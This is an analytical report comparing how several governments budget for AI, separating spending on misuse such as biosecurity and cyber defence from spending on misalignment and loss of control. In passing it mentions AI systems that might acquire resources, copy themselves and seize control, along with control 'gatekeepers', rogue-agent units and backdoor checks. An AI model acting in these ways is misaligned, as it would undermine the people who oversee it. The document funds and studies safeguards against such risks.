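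Canada's pledge of 500 megawatts of computing has no price attached. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) cites a consultancy's estimate that the country has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity today. The government plans to use backstops, which are promises to cover losses, and offtake agreements, which are promises to make sure that somebody buys the output. Suppose ten start-ups agree to buy C$10 million of computing each from a new data centre, and the government guarantees the whole C$100 million. If three of them go bankrupt, it may have to pay up to C$30 million, and if none do, it pays nothing. A guarantee can therefore bring in a lot of private money while barely appearing in the government's accounts, and safety spending has no similar tool.

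On 26 November the government also announced that the Compute Access Fund, now worth C$1 billion, would pay 80% of a company's costs if it buys from a "sovereign" provider (BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026)). This is fairly good evidence that ministers worry about dependence on foreign suppliers, because they attached the condition to the funding and didn't just express the concern in a speech.

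### What the Canadian figures show

Canada's largest new safety budget item is C$176.3 million for a regulator. *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (Cole, 2026) describes a commission that will oversee privacy in the private sector and hold social media and chatbot companies to account for online harms. It could order audits and fine companies up to C$10 million or 3% of their global revenue, whichever is higher. Its funding averages about C$35 million a year, more than three times the safety institute's original C$10 million a year.

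Most of that money will go on privacy and social media, and Parliament has yet to pass the privacy bill that part of the commission's work depends on. But the commission's remit includes chatbots that harm children, and the size of the budget line suggests that ministers respond more readily to harms that voters already see than to those that specialists predict. The figure is also net of expected revenue. Collins (2026), in *Budget 2026: Online safety regulator will cost $176 million over five years*, reports a gross cost above C$200 million, less C$29 million that the government expects to recover in 2030–31, presumably from the companies the commission supervises. If that recovery grew to cover the whole cost, the line would no longer appear in the budget, even if the commission's work stayed the same.

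In *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, the Canadian analyst Osborne (2026) applies revealed preference to the budget, writing that "the scale of the funding reveals Prime Minister Carney's actual priorities". Osborne contrasts the digital funding with C$50 billion for the electricity grid and C$6.5 billion for forestry. But power lines cost more than regulators, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean a higher priority. The comparison also treats the grid as separate from AI. The AI strategy depends on more electricity for Canadian data centres, so some of the C$50 billion will help AI too.

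Britain is a closer comparison for Canada because its AI plan also funded computing, adoption and a safety institute. The British institute, AISI, received 12% of that plan, while the Canadian institute received about 2% of each Canadian package. Canada allocated a much larger share to computing, but a country with little computing power of its own might do that regardless of how dangerous it thought AI was.

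### Who pays for InvestAI?

The European Union's headline figures are harder to interpret because they combine money from several governments and private investors. The EU's own budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income. Member states set its spending limits for seven years at a time, and the current period ends in 2027.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission proposed to add €50 billion. Of the total, €20 billion was for AI gigafactories, very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European firms could train the most complex models. The Commission said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes, and it invited member states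 to add money from their regional development funds.

None of the €200 billion was therefore an appropriation, and three-quarters of it was not public money. Under the Commission's later plan for the gigafactories, the EU would pay up to 17% of the capital cost, participating countries would pay at least as much, and private consortia would pay the rest. For a €4 billion gigafactory, the EU would pay at most €680 million. If it paid that much and the countries matched it exactly, private investors would need to supply €2.64 billion, or 66%.

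The EU says it is funding the gigafactories because it fears depending on American and Chinese technology, the same motive behind Canada's sovereign computing. The gigafactories therefore belong under building and adoption.

### The EU's own programmes

The EU pays for most of its direct work on AI through two programmes. Horizon Europe funds research, and Digital Europe funds the deployment of technology, including computing, cybersecurity and training. The Commission has said it spends about €1 billion a year on AI through the two programmes. For 2025 to 2027 it set aside €1.3 billion of Digital Europe's budget for AI, cybersecurity and digital skills together, and the AI part covers both adoption and safety.

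In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion for 2028–2034, with €409 billion for a new European Competitiveness Fund. That figure includes €175 billion for Horizon Europe. About €51.5 billion would go to "digital leadership", roughly five times what the EU now spends on comparable work. The new fund would absorb Digital Europe. The proposal needs the unanimous agreement of the member states and the consent of the European Parliament.

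If they accept it, AI safety money will become harder to trace, since the Commission could shift sums within a much bigger and more flexible fund. The fivefold rise for digital technology comes under the heading of competitiveness, which suggests that the Commission is responding to fears of economic decline rather than to AI risk. The AI Office's work would be a tiny part of the total, even if its staff were very worried about dangerous models.

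### The AI Office and its tender

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act refers to "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Office is part of a Commission department, so its staff salaries are part of the Commission's general administrative costs, and its projects use money from programmes such as Digital Europe.

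Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, gave these figures in a written answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. He had asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Much of the rest of the Office promotes AI, so its total headcount would overstate the spending on safety.

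Assuming that a post, temporary or permanent, costs between €100,000 and €190,000 a year with overheads, 140 people cost roughly €14 million to €27 million a year, and the 40 in the safety unit cost €4 million to €8 million. In July 2026, a month before its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect, the European Commission (2026) advertised for technology specialists and three other kinds of expert to "reinforce the AI Office".

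The Office also buys outside help in assessing general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9,080,000 tender for this work, divided into six lots. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, the Digital Europe programme pays for it, and bids were due on 25 August 2025.

| Lot | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
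| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8m | 20% |
| Cyber offence | €2.0m | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.8m | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, and a sixth lot for general testing tools | €2.28m together | 25% |

This is one of the few public documents that list a separate price for studying loss of control. The two lots that deal most directly with misuse, on weapons and cyberattacks, total €3.8 million, about twice the amount for loss of control. The comparable ratio in Britain's October package was about eight to one.

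The contrast between British and European spending is weaker evidence of different priorities than it seems, because the British money buys a laboratory and network defences while the European money buys only assessment. Measuring whether a model can help to build a weapon may cost about as much as measuring whether it resists being switched off, but defending a country against weapons costs far more. The European lots may also be nearly equal because an official went down a list of risks and gave each a similar amount, in which case they reveal no ranking. Still, the Commission funded assessment of loss of control on the same terms as biological weapons.

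Contracts followed in early 2026. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, will lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium, had already built biological tests for the American CAISI. If the EU can reuse some of that work, €1.8 million may pay for more testing than it would if the EU were starting from scratch.

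In early 2025, France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, without setting up a new legal body. The institute brings together four existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and a computer science research institute, so much of the cost of testing sits inside their budgets and isn't shown separately.

### When companies pay for the tests

The EU budgets little public money for AI risks, but it has some of the strictest rules on advanced AI anywhere. Under the AI Act, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion,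 the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, about 165 times the value of the whole tender.

Suppose the EU requires ten companies to spend €5 million a year each on tests, and a public laboratory in another country does the same tests for the same price. The other country's budget shows €50 million a year for model testing, and the EU's shows nothing. The two governments may be equally worried, and their citizens are equally well protected, but a ranking by public spending would put the other country at the top and the EU at the bottom.

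Adding the companies' costs to the public total can overstate how much spending the law caused, because some of these companies tested their models before the law required it. If each would have spent €4 million of its €5 million anyway, the law has added only €1 million per company, or €10 million in all, and the other €40 million reflects the companies' own priorities. Outsiders rarely know how much the companies would have spent without the law. Tengs and Heinzerling disagreed over much the same question about pollution controls.

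Companies that run their own tests also have reasons to test gently. A strict law therefore depends on officials who can tell a thorough evaluation from a weak one, and that work does need public money. The AI Office explains in the European Commission's notice to bidders, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that it issued the tender because it needs outside contractors to carry out its enforcement tasks, which include evaluating models and asking companies to restrict those that break the rules.

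The relevant European figure is therefore the cost of checking companies, and whether it is enough depends on how many there are. Probably no more than a few dozen firms in the world can train models of this size, so the EU's safety unit, with over 40 people, has roughly one or two officials per company. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has more experts but cannot fine anyone.

Whether the EU's approach is serious or merely inexpensive depends on how the Commission uses its powers, including how often it demands documents, runs its own tests or orders a company to change a model. The budget doesn't show this, because a regulator that never uses its powers could cost the same €20 million a year as one that companies readily obey.

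The €20 billion for the gigafactories is about 2,200 times the tender, but the EU would pay only part of it. If €20 billion were the whole cost and the EU paid its maximum of 17%, it would contribute €3.4 billion, about 370 times the tender. The second ratio is fairer, though it still leaves out what companies spend on testing.

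## What do India, South Korea, Japan and China pay for?

India has set a budget for each part of its national AI programme, including "Safe & Trusted AI", which gets about 0.2% of the money. Japan divides its AI spending into four categories, including trustworthiness. South Korea announces totals and large purchases but has no category for safety. China publishes no total for its AI spending.

### India: one rupee in every 507

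In March 2024 India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion) over five years. The prime minister's office opened its announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, with four points: public computing power, Indian-made models, finance for start-ups, and home-grown tools for "Safe, Trusted and Ethical AI". The government later broke down the budget in a written answer to the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024).

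| Part of the mission | ₹ crore, five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up finance | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

The budget allots Safe & Trusted AI ₹20.46 crore out of ₹10,371.92 crore, or 0.197%. Spread evenly over five years, that is about ₹4.1 crore a year, or roughly half a million dollars. The government set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies as it did for Safe & Trusted AI, according to the website veda.ng.

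The price of computing explains much less of safety's small share in India than it did in Canada. Excluding computing power, safety's share of the Indian budget rises only from 0.2% to 0.35%, because start-ups, skills and the innovation centre also get far more than safety. Safety was one of the announcement's four points, but it was the smallest line in the budget.

The line may still be small partly because safety work is cheap, since a few engineers can write a tool that checks a model for bias. It is also mixed, because "safe, trusted and ethical" can cover biased or faulty systems as well as dangerous ones. The spending fits what ministers talk about. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian policy institute Takshashila Institution, counts 11 mentions of AI in the February 2026 budget speech, all concerning uses in governance, farming, accessibility, education and skills.

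The five-year outlay is a maximum, and the yearly sums have fallen far below it. Each Indian budget gives planned spending for the coming year, a revised estimate for the current year, and actual spending for the previous year.

| Financial year | Budget (₹ crore) | Revised estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | – |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

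The 2024–25 budget and revised estimate come from Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*, and the other figures from the Takshashila Institution. In its first year, the mission spent 3.5% of that year's original budget. If it spends everything now planned for the next two years, its three-year total will be about ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the outlay. To spend the full outlay by March 2029, the government would have to spend about ₹4,276 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the current budget.

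Despite low spending, the mission has secured 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, against a first target of 10,000, according to the government's press office, PIB. Private companies largely supply the chips and the government subsidises their use, so its spending lags behind the announcements.

Nobody outside the government can tell how much has gone to safety. According to veda.ng, ministers gave Parliament the planned split and the yearly cash in February 2026, but not the spending on each part. If Safe & Trusted AI received its planned 0.197% of the first year's ₹19.24 crore, it got about ₹380,000 (roughly $4,500). It may have got much more, since a small grant programme can start faster than a computing scheme, or it may have got nothing.

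### South Korea's chips and its missing heading

President Lee Jae-myung's government wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Its official plan for 2026 to 2028, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers twelve areas, including computing infrastructure, Korean models, easier regulation, defence and culture. None of the twelve is named for safety, but "ethics, safety and trust" is one item within one of the government's 123 national policy tasks, according to *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (Kim, 2026), a professor's guide to public AI funding.

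South Korea's government proposed spending ₩10.1 trillion on AI in 2026, Asia Business Daily reported in August 2025. This included ₩2.6 trillion for spreading AI through society and public services and ₩7.5 trillion for training and infrastructure, according to Kaohoon International's *S.Korea Unveils Record AI, Defence Budget*. These two sums add up to the total, so any money for safety is included in them. The National Assembly passed a budget with nearly ₩10 trillion for AI in December 2025.

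BizHankook, a Korean business site, reported worries that the money would be wasted, because the government had exempted many AI projects from the usual feasibility studies and several ministries were competing to run the same schemes. The exemptions also make the budget weaker evidence of which parts of AI policy officials thought most valuable, because a feasibility study makes them compare a project with its alternatives. Without those comparisons, the total mostly shows how much the president wants AI in general.

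The 2027 proposal, which the cabinet approved on 1 September 2026, is much larger. Total government spending would rise 12.8% to ₩821 trillion, the biggest yearly increase in the country's history, Kim, Lee and Kim reported for Reuters. A windfall made this possible, so ministers could give more to AI without cutting other spending. *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) reports that AI funding would rise by 67%. That increase would bring the 2026 AI budget to nearly ₩17 trillion.

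Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) has a higher figure, ₩21.3 trillion, because it adds three industrial "mega-projects", one of them for semiconductors. The main AI items in its report are these:

| Item in the 2027 proposal | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 advanced GPUs | ₩3.9tn | Building and adoption |
| "Physical AI", which controls robots and other machines | ₩3.1tn | Building and adoption |
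| Training data | ₩800bn | Building and adoption |
| Public AI services | ₩250bn | Building and adoption |
| AI security model against cyber threats | ₩70bn | Protection against misuse |

The security model is the only one of these items that addresses a danger. Its ₩70 billion (about $51 million) is 0.3% of the ₩21.3 trillion, or 0.4% of ₩17 trillion. The chips would cost 56 times as much. The government also wants the security model to be Korean-made, so the item is partly an industrial subsidy.

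The headline figures for 2026 and 2027 include no amount for the Korean AI Safety Institute, although it has existed since November 2024. It is part of a large state research institute for electronics and telecommunications and probably gets its money through that body's general grant, so the missing amount doesn't show that the government stopped funding it.

South Korea also relies on law. Under the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Operators of AI in sensitive fields such as health care must manage its risks, and developers of the largest models must assess and reduce theirs. As in the EU, most of the cost falls on companies. But the maximum fine in the Act as passed is ₩30 million, about $22,000, which is very little for a large developer, while the EU can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Because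 the penalty is so small, the Act is weaker evidence that the government fears these risks than its list of duties suggests.

### Japan's two budgets

Japan's government aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", according to its first AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet Office (2026) published in English in January. It wants AI to be safe and fair to "dispel public anxiety", so that more people will try it. Canadian ministers make the same argument.

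By July 2026 the Japanese government was describing a wider range of dangers. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the draft of a second plan, covers deepfakes, large outages caused by chains of faults, unclear responsibility for what AI agents do, job losses, and cyberattacks that agents carry out by themselves. It also calls for police to prepare for fraudsters and terrorists who use AI. The passage on autonomous cyberattacks comes closest to describing loss of control, but it doesn't make clear whether a person would have started the attacks.

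Japan's main annual budget alone badly understates the country's safety spending. The fiscal year starts in April, and the government often adds a supplementary budget late in the year. Ministries spend much of that money in the following fiscal year. The Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* covers the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, and its *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* covers the main budget for fiscal 2026. Both use the same four headings.

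| Heading | Supplementary, fiscal 2025 | Main budget, fiscal 2026 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI | ¥360.5bn | ¥455.9bn | ¥816.4bn |
| Using AI | ¥50.2bn | ¥43.8bn | ¥94.0bn |
| Making AI trustworthy | ¥24.0bn | ¥1.1bn | ¥25.1bn |
| Working alongside AI | ¥3.3bn | ¥1.9bn | ¥5.2bn |
| Total | ¥438.0bn | ¥502.7bn | ¥940.7bn |

Trustworthiness gets 0.2% of the main budget, the same share as in India, but 5.5% of the supplementary budget and 2.7% of the two together. The government brought its expansion of safety work forward into the supplementary budget, which parliament passed first, so comparing the main budget with the ministries' request for 2026 is even more misleading than looking at the main budget alone. The ministries had asked for ¥3.6 billion to ensure that AI is used properly, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, and the main budget provides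 ¥1.1 billion for trustworthiness. This looks like a cut of about 70%, although the headings differ slightly.

The industry ministry's new AI model for robots and other machines gets ¥387.3 billion, 77% of the main budget. Trustworthiness gets about 1% of the rest. The heading for using AI also includes military work, and research on an unmanned combat vehicle gets ¥6.8 billion, six times the amount for trustworthiness.

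The totals leave out most support for chips, as well as programmes whose AI component officials couldn't separate, including new research on cyber defence. According to Yang's *Japan quadruples chip and physical AI spending, deepens state backing for Rapidus*, the industry ministry's funding for chips and AI was due to nearly quadruple in fiscal 2026. Rapidus is a state-backed company that hopes to make advanced chips in Japan.

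### A bigger institute in Tokyo

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, inside a government agency for information technology. In April 2026 the institute had 31 staff, including people who also had other jobs, and it had received ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. These figures come from the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute.

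Officials wrote in the plan that the institute could not build its own testing tools or evaluate models itself, and that it did not check models for hidden back doors or attempts to steer users' opinions. It had mostly written guides for companies. They blamed a shortage of staff and money, and noted that the British and American institutes had far more of both.

Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 gave the institute ¥8.8 billion, 23 times the earlier sum. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan, that is £44 million, nearly three-quarters of the £60 million a year that Britain had planned for AISI in October 2025. But the Japanese money is a one-off. It can pay contractors to write software, while hiring permanent experts requires confidence that their salaries will continue. The Cabinet Office recognised this and said the government should consider how to provide stable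 funding, partly through a change in the law.

Staffing plans also fall short of the stated ambition. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain. The April roadmap plans for 60 within a year and 100 within three. To get there faster, the Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years. Five of them would work on guidelines for fields such as health care and robotics, and three on security. If the ministries keep paying them, the institute's budget will understate what its work costs.

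The industry ministry (METI) expects the money to increase private investment in AI. Its project plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), promises a guide to AI agents, a tool for evaluating their risks, three datasets and a testing program. It also says that weak procedures for handling AI incidents could discourage companies from using AI. The roadmap calls for the institute to test whether models help to make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright, but the roadmap's examples don't include tests for loss of control.

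The incentives are mixed, but the institute's change in size is good evidence that someone senior reconsidered it, as with AISI's extra £120 million. Takaichi's public instruction included a comparison to another country, and money followed within weeks. She gave it in a list of orders that also covered government use of AI, Japanese models for robots and more than ¥1 trillion of AI investment, so safety rose alongside other AI priorities.

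It is harder to tell how much Japan will spend on AI safety next. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office asked for ¥100.9 billion in fiscal 2027 to spread AI through particular industries. Its *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026) mentions evaluating advanced models' safety and risks as part of that request. If evaluation got 1% of the money, it would receive about ¥1 billion, roughly as much as the whole trustworthiness heading in the 2026 main budget. At 10% it would receive more than the institute's ¥8.8 billion. The office also asked for ¥449 million for a line that includes investigations under Japan's AI law, nearly five times the 2026 figure of ¥91 million, but that money would also help pay for an international AI summit.

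### What can be traced in China

Chinese official guidance warns explicitly that people could lose control of AI. China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which includes a warning about control. In September 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the danger that AI systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

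China also announced two AI initiatives in the summer of 2025, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's plan: a 13-point proposal for global AI governance, including a new international organisation based in Shanghai, and an "AI+" policy to build AI into the whole economy in stages up to 2035. Neither has a public budget figure.

The money is visible in fragments:

- **Central government budget.** The finance ministry publishes planned spending on science and technology as a single sum, about 398 billion yuan in 2025, without separating AI.
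- **Research grants.** The National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, publishes calls for proposals. Some have invited work on aligning language models with human values. A call shows how many grants are on offer and roughly how large they are, but not what universities spend on the subject in total.
- **State investment funds.** A national AI fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and the third phase of the national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion. Much of that capital comes from state banks and other state-owned companies.
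- **Local subsidies.** In July 2025 Shanghai offered 1 billion yuan in vouchers, most of it to help companies pay for computing power.

These amounts can't be added together. The chip fund's capital will be paid in and invested over years, and if the fund sells its shares at a profit, the state will have spent nothing in the end. Shanghai's vouchers are a subsidy that the city won't get back. Many projects also draw on several layers of government. Suppose a national fund puts 3 billion yuan into a new robotics fund, a city adds 2 billion and private investors add 5 billion. The national fund announces 3 billion, the city 2 billion and the robotics fund 10 billion. The announcements add up to 15 billion yuan, but public bodies have contributed only 5 billion.

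Safety spending is harder still to find, even though some safety work is funded. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI in July 2025, but no public budget has a line for the laboratory's work on it. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, a network of existing universities and laboratories, began in February 2025. Its members' own budgets probably cover much of the cost, as with France's INESIA.

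Three explanations fit the missing budget line equally well. China may spend very little on controlling AI, it may spend a lot through general grants to laboratories, or it may spend through security bodies that publish almost nothing. Recording China's safety spending as zero would assume the first explanation without evidence. The strong official language doesn't settle the question either, because a framework costs little to write.

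### Do few frontier developers explain the small shares?

India, South Korea and Japan, the three countries with usable figures, spend most on computing power, models and applications, and justify safety mainly as a condition for wider use. In an ordinary year, spending they label as safety or trust is a fraction of 1% of the total. China's official aims are similar, but there are no usable figures to show whether its spending is too.

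India, South Korea and Japan have few companies that train the most capable models, so a small testing budget could be sensible. A government has less power to change a model its companies didn't build, and results from American or British tests of a new American model may be useful in Tokyo and Seoul too. Japan and South Korea belong to a ten-member international network for testing advanced AI, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), and Japan leads its work on joint tests, so both can reasonably expect to share in what others learn. India isn't a member, so this argument explains its 0.2% less well.

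Other evidence suggests that ministers have more choice than the argument implies. Canada also has few frontier developers, yet it gave its safety institute about 2% of each package. Japan increased its institute's funding 23-fold without a sudden rise in the number of companies training frontier models. A prime minister decided on the increase amid growing public worry about AI.

The argument applies only to testing. A Korean hospital can be attacked with a model built in California, so a country that imports all its AI still needs cyber defence. Much of that spending is outside its AI budget, so the small shares understate what it spends on protection against misuse more than what it spends on testing.

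The argument will also weaken if current plans succeed. South Korea wants its 10,000 new chips for a frontier-level model of its own, and Japan is spending ¥387.3 billion on a model for machines that will work beside people. Foreign institutes may not test these models first, or at all. China is already in that position, since its companies build some of the strongest models outside the United States. Its safety spending is also the hardest for outsiders to measure.

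## How much goes to misuse and how much to misalignment?

Britain is almost certainly planning to spend more on misuse than on misalignment. Figures from most other governments don't show which risk gets more, because the money that might address either one is in mixed budget lines.

### Sorting the money

A simple rule can be used to compare spending on misuse and misalignment. A budget line that names a misuse threat, such as hackers or biological weapons, counts entirely as misuse, and one that names alignment, control, interpretability or loss of control counts entirely as misalignment. A mixed line counts as a range, from none of its money to all of it. Lines for computing power, adoption and competition with rival states don't count.

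Suppose a government budgets £50 million for defence against hackers, £10 million for alignment research and £40 million for an institute that studies both misuse and misalignment. If the institute spent everything on misalignment, each risk would get £50 million. If it spent everything on misuse, misuse would get £90 million and misalignment £10 million. The ratio of misuse to misalignment spending is therefore between one to one and nine to one, even if the institute spends some of its money on neither risk.

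The rule classifies spending by the purpose ministers give for it, not by its effects. Cyber defence therefore counts as spending on misuse, even though it would also help to stop a rogue agent. Somebody also has to read each line, because a keyword search can misclassify it. The AI Action Plan calls for tests of Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", as NIST (2026) noted in a March presentation. A search for "alignment" would count those tests as work on misalignment, although they are about censorship and competition with China.

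### Britain's totals

The October 2026 Budget gives £319 million to four items that are explicitly for countering misuse: biosecurity, the centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, the Cyber Shield and the cyber security of public services. Only the £40 million unit for rogue agents is explicitly for control, and AISI's extra £120 million covers both misuse and control.

Others read the package in much the same way. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) described the part announced before Budget day as "largely geared towards defending against health and security threats". In the HM Treasury announcement, security minister Dan Jarvis spoke of staying ahead of "those who seek to use AI to do us harm", which describes misuse.

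AISI also has the £240 million that ministers planned for April 2026 to March 2030. That money is just as mixed between misuse and misalignment, and including it triples the amount that could count as either.

| | October 2026 package | Package plus AISI's 2026–2030 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Names misuse | £319m | £319m |
| Names misalignment | £40m | £40m |
| Mixed | £120m | £360m |
| Possible total for misuse | £319m–£439m | £319m–£679m |
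| Possible total for misalignment | £40m–£160m | £40m–£400m |
| Misuse money per £1 for misalignment | £2–£11 | £0.80–£17 |

As calculated earlier, misuse gets between two and eleven times as much as misalignment in the October package alone. Once AISI's existing budget is included, the range becomes so wide that misalignment could come out ahead. (The larger total assumes that the October money, which has no stated period, falls within the same four years.)

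For spending on misalignment to match spending on misuse, AISI would have to spend £279 million of its £360 million (78%) on misalignment and nothing on misuse. If it spent the rest of its budget on misuse, misalignment's share would have to be 89%. Neither split is plausible for an institute that regularly tests models' hacking skills.

This argument is weakest on biosecurity, because part of that spending is ordinary public health. Without the £165 million for biosecurity, the budget lines that name misuse total £154 million. Spending on misalignment would then equal spending on misuse if AISI put about two-thirds of its money into misalignment and the rest into misuse. That share is still higher than the evidence of AISI's work suggests, but it is not absurd.

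### The Alignment Project

The clearest example of public money for misalignment is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that AISI launched in July 2025. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and it can also offer access to computing. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services at the launch. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project.

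Only part of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, so public bodies provided at most £21.4 million. The government gave no amounts for the other contributions. The public total is almost certainly lower, because the 16 funders listed in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also include Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropies. Five of the 16 are government bodies: the institute itself, UKRI and ARIA in Britain, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. A sixth, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, gets some of its money from governments.

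Officials also describe the total in different ways. AISI writes that it awarded "over £27 million", while the minister Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, described a consortium distributing "up to £27m". The difference is probably small.

The fund may be a one-off. In February the government promised a second round for the summer, but AISI has since written on the project's website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It does expect to offer other academic grants. The first projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their results.

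Ministers defended even this fund partly as a way to spread AI use. Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research tackles this barrier. At the launch, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gave a more direct reason, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time" and warning that capable, misaligned systems could act in ways beyond human control.

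### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved from one category towards another, but its headline budget is still £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another system's proposed actions against a mathematical description of what is safe. People could then use powerful AI for jobs such as running an energy grid, with numerical guarantees that it would not cause certain kinds of harm. ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, according to its list of past calls, and then cancelled the award.

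David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million team would have developed anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

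ARIA has since turned the programme's applied work towards cyber security. Under its latest call, teams write critical software and use AI to help prove mathematically that the software has certain security properties. A computer checks each proof, and a separate team then attacks the finished system. Dalrymple's leading example was a firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the open internet.

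Protecting a water system from hackers is work against misuse. But Dalrymple also wanted the tools to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves, which is work on control, so the programme is now a mixed budget line. Adding all £59 million to the larger British total would widen the range only slightly, to between £0.70 and £18 of misuse money for every £1 of misalignment money.

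The change is poor evidence that ARIA became less worried about control. Dalrymple cancelled the award because he thought the money would now achieve less, and he had come to expect AI to change society sooner.

### American, Canadian and European programmes

The United States has funded work close to misalignment, usually under other names. The NSF ran a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and announced $10.9 million of awards in 2023. The programme invited research on making machine-learning systems safe, including ways to look inside a trained model for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Its grants could also pay for work on safer robots or vehicles, so it covered accidents as well as misalignment.

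DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to build systems that could explain their decisions to users. DARPA found that users preferred these systems to ones that gave only a decision. The programme counts as misalignment under the rule because it concerned interpretability, but its main purpose was to help people judge when to trust a machine. The AI Action Plan recommended a new DARPA programme on interpretability and control but provided no money for it.

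DARPA has also influenced the British work. A decade ago, its programme on formally verified software showed that mathematical proof could make software much harder to hack. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Canada pays for some alignment research through the British fund, to which both its safety institute and CIFAR contribute. The British government did not say how much either contributes. The EU's €1.8 million for assessing loss of control pays for tests of existing models, not research on how to build safer ones.

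Excluding the American programmes, these governments have set aside at most about £63 million of public money explicitly for misalignment: £40 million for Britain's unit for rogue agents, up to £21.4 million in the Alignment Project and €1.8 million from the EU. Britain's biosecurity line alone is more than two and a half times that total.

### How AISI divides its work

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year but does not break it down by risk. Its agendas, publications, grants and job adverts give some idea of the split.

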